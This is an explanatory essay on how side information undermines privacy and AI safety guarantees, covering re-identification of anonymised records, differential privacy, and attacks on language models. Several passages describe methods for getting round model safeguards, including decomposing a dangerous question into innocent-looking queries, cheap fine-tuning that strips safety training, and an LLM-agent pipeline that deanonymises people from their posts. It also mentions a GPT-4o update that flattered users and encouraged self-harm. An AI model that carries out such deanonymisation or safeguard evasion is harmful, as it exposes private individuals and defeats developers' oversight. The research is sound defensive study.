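# Side Information and AI Safety Guarantees: What Safeguards Assume the Attacker Does Not Know

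## What is side information, and why do safety claims depend on it?

Side information is anything a person knows or has, apart from the protected material itself, that helps them work out what a safeguard hides. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, also call it auxiliary information, external knowledge or background knowledge. It has long been a problem for publishers of medical records and census tables, because a reader who knows a little about someone can still identify that person in a table without names. AI companies now make similar promises, such as that a model has forgotten someone's records or will not help make a weapon. Whether such a promise holds often depends on what the person asking already knows.

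### A hundred patients

Suppose a hospital with 100 patients publishes a case report about one of them. The report leaves out his name but shows that he is in his sixties. Ten of the patients are in their sixties, so a stranger with only a list of the patients and their ages has a one in ten chance of guessing which one he is. The hospital may consider that risk acceptable.

A neighbour, however, has heard which day the man in the report arrived, and ten of the hundred patients arrived that day. If age and day of arrival are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, then about one patient fits both facts (a tenth of a tenth of the hundred). The neighbour may therefore be able to identify the man from the same report that left the stranger with ten names.

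The neighbour is an attacker (also called an "adversary" or "intruder"), meaning anyone who tries to obtain what a safeguard should withhold, whether out of malice or curiosity. His side information is the day of arrival. The hospital lacked a threat model, which is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. In a threat model for the stranger, the goal would be the name, the knowledge would be the list of patients and ages, the access would be to the report, and the resources would be an afternoon's work. The neighbour's threat model would differ only in the knowledge entry, but that difference removes most of the protection.

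Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference. An attacker's prior is the set of probabilities he gives to the possible answers before he sees the output, and his posterior is the set he gives them afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds, where 1 to 9 means the same as a probability of one in ten:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of this evidence if the guess is right ÷ chance of it if the guess is wrong)

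Mr Hall is a patient in his sixties who arrived on the day the neighbour heard about. The stranger starts with a hundred possible names, so his prior odds that the report describes Mr Hall are 1 to 99. If it does, it was certain to give an age in the sixties. If it describes one of the other 99 patients, nine of whom are in their sixties, the chance of that was 9 in 99, or 1 in 11. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 11, which takes them to 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, and gives the stranger's probability of one in ten. The neighbour already knew the day of arrival, which ten patients fit, so he starts at 1 to 9. The same factor of 11 raises his odds to 11 to 9, a probability of 55 per cent. The hospital chose the factor of 11 but had no control over each reader's prior odds.

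The neighbour is not certain, because "about one patient" is an average and others in their sixties may have arrived on the same day as Mr Hall. For the man in the report, there is about a two in five chance that none of the other nine patients in their sixties arrived on his day. If none did, a neighbour who can find out the arrival days can identify him for certain. This calculation also assumes that arrival day is independent of age. If the hospital runs a clinic for older people on that day, all ten may have arrived together, and knowing the day would add nothing to what the neighbour learned from the report.

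The same arithmetic applies to language models. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) compare the probability an attacker assigns to the correct answer to a dangerous question before and after an exchange with a model. The same reply can therefore count as a serious leak for one attacker and no leak for another who already knew the answer.

According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a work on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, a claim about an attack is meaningful only under an explicit threat model. A safety claim needs one for the same reason. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues give a good example in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). They study whether an attacker can use a model's ordinary answers to work out a secret number in the text the model is working from. The attacker knows which model it is and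 what sort of text it works from, but does not know the secret or need the operator's exact instructions. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows how many digits the secret has and that the operator has told the model which value to protect. Fairoze and colleagues identify these last two assumptions as important, so readers can judge whether they would hold in a real attack.

### Five kinds of side information

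The neighbour knew a fact about the target. Relatives, colleagues and employers know many such facts without having looked for them, and they need no technical skill to use them.

An attacker may instead know how the system works. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses it as any customer would. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers know everything, but testers assume a white-box attacker to see how a defence performs in the worst case. Knowledge of one system can also help an attacker against another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers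 may study a model that anyone can download to find weaknesses in similar models that companies keep private.

Attackers can also get side information from other releases. Ganta and colleagues imagine two hospitals in one city that each publish anonymised discharge records. Alice's employer knows her age, 28, her postcode, and that she recently went to both hospitals. Four records in one table and six in the other could be hers, but only one diagnosis, AIDS, appears in both groups, so the employer can infer her diagnosis even though neither table reveals it alone. Privacy researchers use the term composition for combining outputs that are harmless separately into something harmful. The second release can also be an earlier version of the first. For example, someone who kept a copy of a model from before a deletion can compare its answers with those of the new model.

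Expertise in the subject is also side information, though people seldom think of it that way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, includes a diagram that shows the distance between a person and a harmful act as a ladder. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. A model that supplies two rungs may be enough for a specialist who lacks only those two, but of little use to a novice who lacks ten.

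Finally, the attacker may have other tools, including other models. In experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, the attacker was a language model that asked a larger, better guarded model innocent-looking questions and combined the answers. A developer who tests only how its own model responds to a person working alone is assuming that the attacker has no such tools.

### The five safeguards

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a large collection of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it on more data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. The safeguards below act at different points in this process.

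- Machine unlearning alters a trained model to take out the influence of particular training data, such as one person's records or one book. The usual claim is that the model no longer contains the data and so cannot disclose them.
- Capability removal alters a trained model so that it does badly at a whole subject or skill, such as hazardous biology. The usual claim is that the ability has left the weights, so that an attacker who gets past every other barrier finds nothing to use.
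- Training-data filtering takes documents on a dangerous subject out of the collection before training starts. The usual claim is that the model never learns the subject and cannot help anyone with it.
- Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. The usual claim is that users cannot get the harmful answer from the model.
- Output redaction deletes or masks names, numbers and other details in a text before anyone else sees it. The usual claim is that a reader cannot recover those details from what is left.

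*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes the influence of data out of a model, from suppression, which keeps content out of its outputs. Redaction and refusal training are plainly suppression. Filtering is the clearest case of removal, since the text never reaches the model. Unlearning and capability removal are harder to classify, because nobody can find a record in a model's weights and delete it as one would from a database. The sure way to remove the data's influence is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without the deleted data. This is often too expensive for the largest models, so researchers have developed approximations that adjust the existing weights.

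Even the sure method is limited, because it deletes individual documents, while capability removal usually targets general ideas. A developer can leave a particular scientific paper out of the training data, but cannot do the same with an idea that the model pieces together from thousands of other documents.

### Access through a service and access to the weights

What an attacker can do with side information depends on how he reaches the model. Most people send text to a company's service, which runs the model on the company's machines and sends back an answer. The company can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also reverse an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an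 update made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of it a month. People who have the weights can switch off any filter that came with them, and no company sees what they ask. They also have white-box knowledge, which customers of a service lack. They can fine-tune the model on their own documents, which builds their side information into the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work burdensome.

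The boundary between the two kinds of access is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models released with all their data and code. Services that let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download fall in between. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That model is now several generations old, and a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the examples its customers send. Still, a threat model that specifies only that the weights are secret leaves open whether the attacker can retrain the model. The weights could also be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case by December 2025.

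### True as defined

A guarantee can be true as defined and still not support the conclusion people draw from it. The hospital could truthfully say that its case report didn't name the patient. Most people would take this to mean that nobody could identify the patient, which was roughly true of the stranger but not of the neighbour.

Alice's two hospitals had a more exact guarantee. Both tables satisfied k-anonymity, a rule under which every record must look the same as at least k − 1 others in the details an outsider might know, such as age and postcode. One hospital had set k at four and the other at six. Because both tables met the rule, Ganta and colleagues do not describe their attack as exposing a flaw in such schemes, whose designers had not intended them for situations where other organisations publish records about the same people. That defence is fair to the designers but little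 help to Alice, who wanted to know whether her employer could find out. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released, came out of attempts to give a guarantee that does not depend on what the reader already knows.

Tests of AI systems can leave the same gap. Fairoze and colleagues point out that the usual tests of whether a model reveals a secret check only the words of its answers for the secret itself, a paraphrase or a direct implication. Such a test can correctly find that the secret did not appear in the text even when the length, layout or style of the answers varies with the secret. An attacker who has studied that model may be able to learn about the secret from that variation.

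Exact unlearning has an even stricter definition. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and trains a new model from scratch. This gives the strongest possible guarantee about those images, because none of them influenced the new model's weights. But the model may still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because such models generalise from the rest of their training data. The guarantee covers only the data, so a studio would be mistaken to treat it as a guarantee about the pictures the model produces.

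## How did outside knowledge break anonymised data releases?

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave its medical records to researchers and sold them to industry. The records covered about 135,000 employees and their relatives, with nearly a hundred details for each medical visit. The commission had removed the names and believed the rest was anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the state governor's record with a linkage attack, which matches records in a supposedly anonymous release to records about known people held elsewhere.

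### The governor's medical record

Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 20 dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex, and the last three also appeared in the medical data. Six voters shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three were men, and only Weld lived in his postcode area, so a medical record with that birth date, sex and postcode should be his.

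Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census figures that 87 per cent of the US population were probably the only people with their combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full birth date. With the town in place of the postcode the share was 53 per cent, and with the county it was 18 per cent. The postcode figure is so high because the possible combinations far outnumber the people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a century of birth dates, two sexes and five postcodes make 365,000 combinations, and the voter list had only 54,805 people.

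A later estimate was lower. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 61 per cent from the 1990 census and 63 per cent from the 2000 census. He could not explain the gap, because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. In his own method, he took from the census the number of people of each sex and age in each postcode area, and assumed that their birthdays fall evenly across the year. If n people in an area have the same sex and birth year, the chance that one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is

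(364 ÷ 365)^(n − 1)

Among 100 people of the same sex and birth year in one ZIP code, a given person has a 76 per cent chance of being the only one with their birthday. Among 1,000, the chance is only 6 per cent, so a student in a university town, where many people are the same age, is much harder to single out than a pensioner in a village. When Golle combined sex and ZIP code with the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of Americans who were unique fell to 0.2 per cent.

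Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, used the same calculation to question whether the voter list had identified Weld. The list covered about 55 per cent of the city's residents, so another man with Weld's birth date could have lived nearby without being on it. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's postcode area, and for a group of that size the formula gives a 62 per cent chance that nobody else had his birthday. This figure overstates the doubt, because the list had already ruled out the men on it. Barth-Jones estimates that 35 per cent of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same share of the 174 was missing, about 60 men remained to be checked, and the chance that none of them had Weld's birthday was about 85 per cent.

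Barth-Jones is more convincing on why Weld was an unusual target. In May 1996 the governor collapsed at a graduation ceremony. Local television repeatedly showed pictures of the collapse, and newspapers reported his hospital, his stress test and his diagnosis of influenza. A newspaper reader could have recognised his record without any voter list, whereas someone looking for an ordinary resident would not have known whether that person was in the data. The case is therefore poor evidence of the risk to a typical patient. But side information still identified Weld, and a typical patient's colleagues may also know the date of a hospital stay.

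The case also helped to change the rules. Since 2003, US health organisations that use the "Safe Harbor" method of removing identifying details may release only the year of birth and at most the first three digits of the postcode. Barth-Jones describes a 2011 test of this method, in which a team of statisticians assembled by the US health department tried to match about 15,000 hospital records to commercial data they had bought on named people. The hospital system checked the matches and found that two were correct. Even under the most cautious assumptions about what an attacker might know, the team put the risk below 0.22 per cent. Barth-Jones adds that very few people, if any, are known to have been harmed by an attack whose matches someone had verified. This is weaker evidence than the test, because an attacker who identifies a patient has no reason to report it.

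The old attack still works where full birth dates and postcodes are available. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney's team tried it on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes DNA data without names. Of about 579 volunteers who had given their postcode, birth date and sex, the team named 241, or 42 per cent. The project confirmed 97 per cent of those names, counting nicknames, while *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's own Data Privacy Lab, gives a range of 84 to 97 per cent. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that this did not discredit de-identification in general. Its argument is compatible with Sweeney's results, because the volunteers' profiles contained the details that Safe Harbor removes.

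### k-anonymity and three ways around it

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, the rule that Alice's two hospitals followed. To meet it, a publisher gives less precise versions of the details that outsiders are likely to know. These rows come from one of Sweeney's examples, in which k is 2. Only the year of each birth date remains, and an asterisk replaces the last digit of the postcode.

| Race | Born | Sex | Postcode | Problem |
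|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | F | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | F | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | 1964 | F | 0213* | obesity |
| Black | 1964 | F | 0213* | chest pain |
| White | 1964 | M | 0213* | chest pain |
| White | 1964 | M | 0213* | obesity |
| White | 1964 | M | 0213* | short breath |

Someone with a voter list can no longer tie a name to a single row, but an attacker usually wants the diagnosis and does not care which row it comes from. If he knows that a colleague, a Black woman born in 1965, is in the table, he can narrow her record down to the first two rows. Both list hypertension, so he learns her diagnosis. The rule sets a minimum size for each group but does not require the people in it to have different diagnoses.

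Another colleague, born in 1964, matches the third and fourth rows. From the table alone, she is equally likely to have obesity or chest pain. But the attacker sees her every day and knows she is slim, which rules out obesity and reveals that she has chest pain.

Overlapping releases are the third problem. Sweeney warned of this herself, giving an example in which a publisher blurs the same records in two different ways. Each table satisfies the rule, but a reader who matches the two tables on the medical problem can single people out. Her solution was to base every later release on the first. This works only for a publisher who controls all the releases, but Alice's hospitals published independently.

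Ganta and colleagues measured how much an attacker could learn by comparing independent releases. They took two sets of census records, one of about 30,000 people and one of about 70,000, and treated occupation as the secret. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the samples separately, with k set at 5. An attacker who compared the two results could work out the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in the smaller set and about 60 per cent in the larger one. He could narrow it to four possibilities or fewer for more than 60 per cent in the smaller set and about 95 per cent in the larger. These figures assume that he can always find his target's group in each table. In one common type of scheme, a simple guess at the group was right about 70 per cent of the time.

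Larger groups and stricter rules reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. One rule, l-diversity, requires a good mix of sensitive values in every group. This protects the two women who both have hypertension, but not against a second release, because a person's groups in the two releases may still have only one value in common. The stricter rules also make the data less useful. In the larger census set, with k at 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under l-diversity, and to almost 1,300 under t-closeness, which requires each group to resemble the whole table.

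All these rules depend on the publisher's guess about what outsiders know. Sweeney stated this assumption openly. She accepted that a publisher cannot always know what each recipient knows, and suggested that contracts and policies could help protect against knowledge the publisher missed. Differential privacy, which came later, does not require this guess.

### Half a million film-watchers

The publisher of a medical table can at least guess that outsiders may know obvious details such as birth date and postcode. Guessing is harder with film ratings, because somebody might know any of them. In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films, and gave contestants 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. Its website assured customers that even someone who knew all his own ratings "probably couldn't identify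 them reliably", because Netflix had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would need to know. Their program compares a few known ratings with every record in the data. It gives more weight to films that few people have rated, since a match on an obscure film is better evidence than a match on a hit. It picks the best-scoring record only if its score is well above the second best, and otherwise reports no match, because the data included only about one in eight subscribers and the target might not be among them.

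An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's film ratings could single out that subscriber's record in 99 per cent of cases, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. For 68 per cent of subscribers, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. For the other 32 per cent, two such ratings typically narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about eight subscribers. An attacker who knew no dates could still single out 84 per cent of subscribers from eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

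A short calculation shows why so little is needed. Suppose that a stranger's record has a one in ten chance of agreeing with any single fact the attacker knows, such as a certain rating for a certain film. If the facts are independent, the number of wrong records that agree with all m facts, out of N records, is about

N × (1 ÷ 10)^m

For Netflix's 480,189 subscribers and eight facts, this comes to 0.005, so a record that fits is almost certainly the right one. If the company had released ten times as many records, the attacker would have needed only one more fact. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove more generally that the number of facts needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the database.

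Most of Narayanan and Shmatikov's results come from simulated attackers given ratings from the data itself. They also tried a real source, the public ratings on the film website IMDb. The site's terms limited them to a few dozen users, and they found two apparent matches. The best-matching record led the next one by 28 standard deviations for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than two. Nobody confirmed the two identities, and the sample was too small to show how many IMDb users were at risk. Altering the data also gave little protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the records of two acquaintances and compared them with the original ratings. At most one of 306 ratings had changed in one record, and five of 229 in the other.

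Film ratings can reveal sensitive opinions. One of the matched IMDb users had also rated political, religious and gay-themed films on Netflix, and his public ratings gave no hint of those opinions. The attack also undermines the distinction k-anonymity relies on between details that identify people and details that need protection, because a rating that identifies a subscriber to anyone who already knows it may also be secret from everyone else.

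### What language models changed

Netflix's data came in columns that a program could compare, but most of what people write does not. Two months before Netflix's release, the internet company AOL published its users' search histories without their names. By 8 August 2006, the *New York Times* had reported that AOL had removed the histories. To trace someone from a search history, a person had to read it, guess at a job and a town, and look for someone who fitted. This took time, and only a few identifications became public.

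In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as web search, to identify people from their AOL search histories. They picked 40 long histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which users had searched for their own names. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose these histories for their detail, the result is not an estimate of the risk to AOL users in general.

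Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers. Given eight known ratings, the old program and an agent running GPT-5 both found the right subscriber about 99 per cent of the time. Given only two, GPT-5 succeeded in 79 per cent of cases, against 56 to 60 per cent for the program, while Claude 4.5 did no better than the program. The agents had only general instructions in plain language, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm for the attack.

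Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system to match people across large collections of ordinary text. First, a language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as occupation, interests and writing style. The system then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people have similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates. Next, a model compares those candidates in detail and picks the most likely one, or none. Finally, the system scores its confidence in each match, so an attacker can decide how sure to be before naming anyone.

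Lermen and colleagues' system, which uses language models, correctly found up to 68 per cent of the people who had a true match (recall) when 90 per cent of the matches it named were right (precision). At the same precision, the best method without language models, an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's, found almost none.

To check the answers, the researchers needed accounts they already knew belonged to the same person. For the first test, they found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and hid those accounts among about 89,000 others. For the second, they split the posts of people who discussed films on Reddit into two profiles per person, one from the largest film forum and one from five smaller ones. For the third, they split Reddit users' histories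 into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and added 5,000 other people as decoys. The table gives recall at 99 per cent precision, a stricter standard than the one used for the 68 per cent figure.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
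| Reddit, earlier to later | 5,000 | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

The film test was the hardest because the profiles contained only film reviews, and for almost half of the users, the two profiles shared only one film. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 3 per cent of users with one shared film and 48 per cent of those with ten or more. The number of candidates mattered less. In the LinkedIn test, recall at the same precision was 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent with all 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate from the third test to a million candidates and get recall of about 35 per cent, which they call a coarse estimate.

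These figures probably overstate the risk to someone who is trying to stay anonymous. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not hiding, and may write more freely about themselves than someone with a secret account would. Two halves of one Reddit account are also likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that wrong matches should be no more common on real targets, so that when the system does name someone, it is usually right.

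That argument depends on how many targets have a match to find. In the main tests everyone did, but a real attacker may search a forum his target has never used. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system would still find 9 per cent of matches at 90 per cent precision. Out of a million people sought, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90 per cent, it could wrongly match only one of the other 999,900. The test included only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. The estimate for very rare matches is therefore much less certain than the results in the table.

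The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training. Lermen and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found that results improved when a model used more reasoning effort, which memory alone would not explain.

They also tried the attack on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. An agent with web search tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. As far as the researchers could judge, it named nine correctly and two wrongly. In a larger test on Hacker News users whose identities the researchers knew, the agent named 226 of 338 correctly and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

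The main change is the low cost. Lermen and colleagues point out that their system relies on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. Most people were protected because no investigator would spend hours on them. A threat model that assumed this has to revise its assumption about the attacker's resources, even if the attacker knows nothing new. AI companies could train their models to refuse such work, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop it, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

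### Identification as a by-product

In all these attacks, somebody set out to identify people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether a model would identify people when the user had asked for something else. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives an agent two invented tables of ten records each, one anonymous and one with customer numbers or other identities. Exactly one person appears in both. The task has three versions, which use the same tables but different requests. In the ordinary version, the user might ask whether customers who write reviews go on to spend more. In the second, the user asks for anyone who appears in both tables, and in the third, for one particular person. Each percentage below is the share of 60 cases in which the agent identified the right person.

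| Request | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 77% | 13% | 40% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 92% | 85% | 48% |
| Find a particular person | 98% | 85% | 72% |

The first row means that an analyst could learn someone's identity without seeking it, and would then hold side information. The large differences between models suggest that a model can do the analysis well without identifying people. GPT-5 completed 87 per cent of the ordinary tasks and seldom identified anyone.

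An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's identification rate during ordinary analysis to 7 per cent, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97 to 92 per cent. When the user asked the model to identify a particular person, the same instruction cut Claude's identification rate from 98 to 3 per cent, but its completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 99 to 45 per cent. GPT-5's completion rate fell much less, from 87 to 82 per cent.

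Tables of ten people with one built-in match are much simpler than real data, and Ko and colleagues do not claim to show how often this happens in practice. They also gave an agent 30 real ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked, and asked it to work out who had written them. It correctly named one person from a group of at most 12 possible users. No single message identified that person, but the agent combined a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events mentioned in different conversations, and compared them with public career histories.

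## Can any guarantee hold whatever the attacker already knows?

k-anonymity failed because readers knew more than publishers had guessed. A better guarantee would hold for every reader, whatever he knew. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius described what it would have to prevent. In his definition, a release of statistics discloses something about a person if a reader can use it to work out a fact about that person more accurately than he could have without it. As Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, point out, Dalenius did not think publishers could prevent every such disclosure, which he called "not operationally feasible". Computer scientists later took up the idea as a goal, that a release should teach its readers nothing about any individual. In Bayesian terms, each reader's posterior about each person should equal his prior.

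Someone who intercepts a well-encrypted message learns nothing useful about its contents, whatever they knew beforehand. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can offer the same guarantee.

### Terry Gross's height

Suppose people's exact heights were secret, and a database gave the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns little from this alone, but once he looks up the Lithuanian average, he can subtract two inches to get her exact height. Leaving her out of the database would not have protected her, because the average would have been the same, or nearly the same, without her.

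This is an odd thing for an attacker to know. But Dwork's proof shows that for any useful release, and almost any kind of secret, some piece of side information would have the same effect. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, set out the argument more fully. Its steps are:

1. A release is useful if readers can learn from it the answers to some yes-or-no questions that they could not have predicted. Write those answers as a string of 0s and 1s.
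2. Pick a secret about the data and write it as a string of 0s and 1s too. The proof requires that readers can seldom guess the secret from the release alone, since otherwise the release would have no privacy to lose.
3. Imagine a helper who can see the whole database. The helper knows the secret and also knows what readers will learn from the release.
4. From the answers in step 1, the helper computes a shorter string, the pad, which looks random to anyone who does not know those answers.
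5. The helper compares the secret with the pad digit by digit, and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the secret is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the result is 1101. The helper gives the attacker this result and the method for computing the pad.
6. Without the release, the attacker cannot compute the pad. Any secret could have produced 1101, so he has learned almost nothing.
7. With the release, he learns the answers, computes the pad and compares it with 1101 in the same way, which gives him 1011.

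In the height example, the secret is Terry Gross's height, the pad is the Lithuanian average, and the helper's message is the difference of two inches.

A publisher might try to block the attack by adding random noise to the answers, so that the helper cannot tell exactly what the attacker will see. Dwork therefore computes the pad so that any two sufficiently similar sets of answers produce the same result. The attack then works whenever the noisy answers are close to the true ones, which they must be for the release to be useful. It needs little computing power if the secret is easy to find in the data.

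The proof does not apply to encryption, because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A statistics office cannot separate recipients from attackers this way, since any reader it wants to inform may also be an attacker. Dwork and Naor conclude that the obstacle to a guarantee is the usefulness of the published statistics.

Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived". A helper who knew the secret could simply tell the attacker. The theorem rules out a privacy promise that covers every possible reader, but it does not show that any particular release is dangerous. Because no promise can cover every reader, anyone who promises privacy has to deal with side information in some other way.

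### A promise about one person's data

Dwork's solution starts from the fact that readers can learn about Terry Gross even if she is not in the database. A publisher cannot prevent this, but can promise that her data will make little difference to what they learn.

Call two datasets neighbours if they are the same except for one person's record, which may be different or missing. A procedure K, which must involve some randomness, gives ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

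Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and the publisher chooses ε (epsilon). The two datasets can swap places, so the rule limits the ratio in both directions. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε were zero, every dataset would produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so the release would be worthless.

A procedure without randomness cannot meet this definition if its output ever depends on a single record. Changing that record would make one output impossible and another certain, which violates the definition for any finite ε. Ordinary k-anonymous tables fail the definition for this reason.

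Survey researchers have had a suitable procedure since 1965. In one version, each person asked whether he smokes tosses a coin in secret. If it lands heads, he tells the truth. If it lands tails, he tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A smoker says yes three times in four and a non-smoker once in four. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single yes doesn't prove that someone smokes, but the researcher can estimate how many people smoke by correcting for the coins' known effect on the total.

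A publisher who already holds the true answers can add noise to the result instead. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of patients with a certain disease. One patient's record can change the true count by at most one. The hospital adds a random amount, positive or negative, whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. Any published figure is then at most e^ε times as likely under one true count as under a count that differs by one. The noise averages 1/ε in size, which is one patient when ε is 1 and ten when ε is 0.1. Its size does not depend on the size of the hospital, so it barely affects a count of 20,000 but may be larger than a count of three.

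The definition limits the ratio of probabilities because limiting the difference between them would be too weak. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. Changing one record alters the probability of any output by at most 1/n, which is small in a large database, yet every release exposes somebody. The ratio rule forbids this procedure because it could publish a person's true record from one dataset but never from a neighbouring dataset that lacks that record. Many systems use a relaxed definition that adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the rule. Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that this definition gives meaningful protection when δ is below about ε²/n. If δ is as large as 1/n, it allows the procedure that publishes one person's record at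 random.

### How far epsilon lets the odds move

Suppose an attacker is trying to decide between two neighbouring datasets. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × (Pr[output | D₁] ÷ Pr[output | D₂]) ≤ prior odds × e^ε

The attacker's side information affects only the prior odds. The other factor depends on the procedure, and the publisher has capped it for every possible output. The publisher can therefore state the cap without guessing what readers already know from a voter list, a newspaper or a neighbour.

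An attacker might know every record in the hospital's data except Mr Hall's, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that Mr Hall has the disease. His prior odds are then 1 to 99. If ε is 1, the published count can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7 per cent, and cannot lower the probability below about 0.37 per cent. The table shows the highest posterior probability for other values of ε.

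| ε | Largest increase in odds | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 | 72 billion times | over 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

At an ε of 25, the bound guarantees almost nothing, since it allows someone who thought a fact almost impossible to become almost certain of it. In the hospital's case, the noise would average a twenty-fifth of a patient, so a reader who rounded the published figure to the nearest whole number would get the true count wrong only about four times in a million. Some procedures leak less than their ε allows, but the theorem does not guarantee this, so somebody would have to measure the leak.

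### Adding up releases

Differential privacy also deals with the problem of overlapping releases, which defeated k-anonymity. Suppose two procedures with separate noise use the same person's data. The probability of any pair of outputs is the product of their probabilities, so the ratio for the pair is at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

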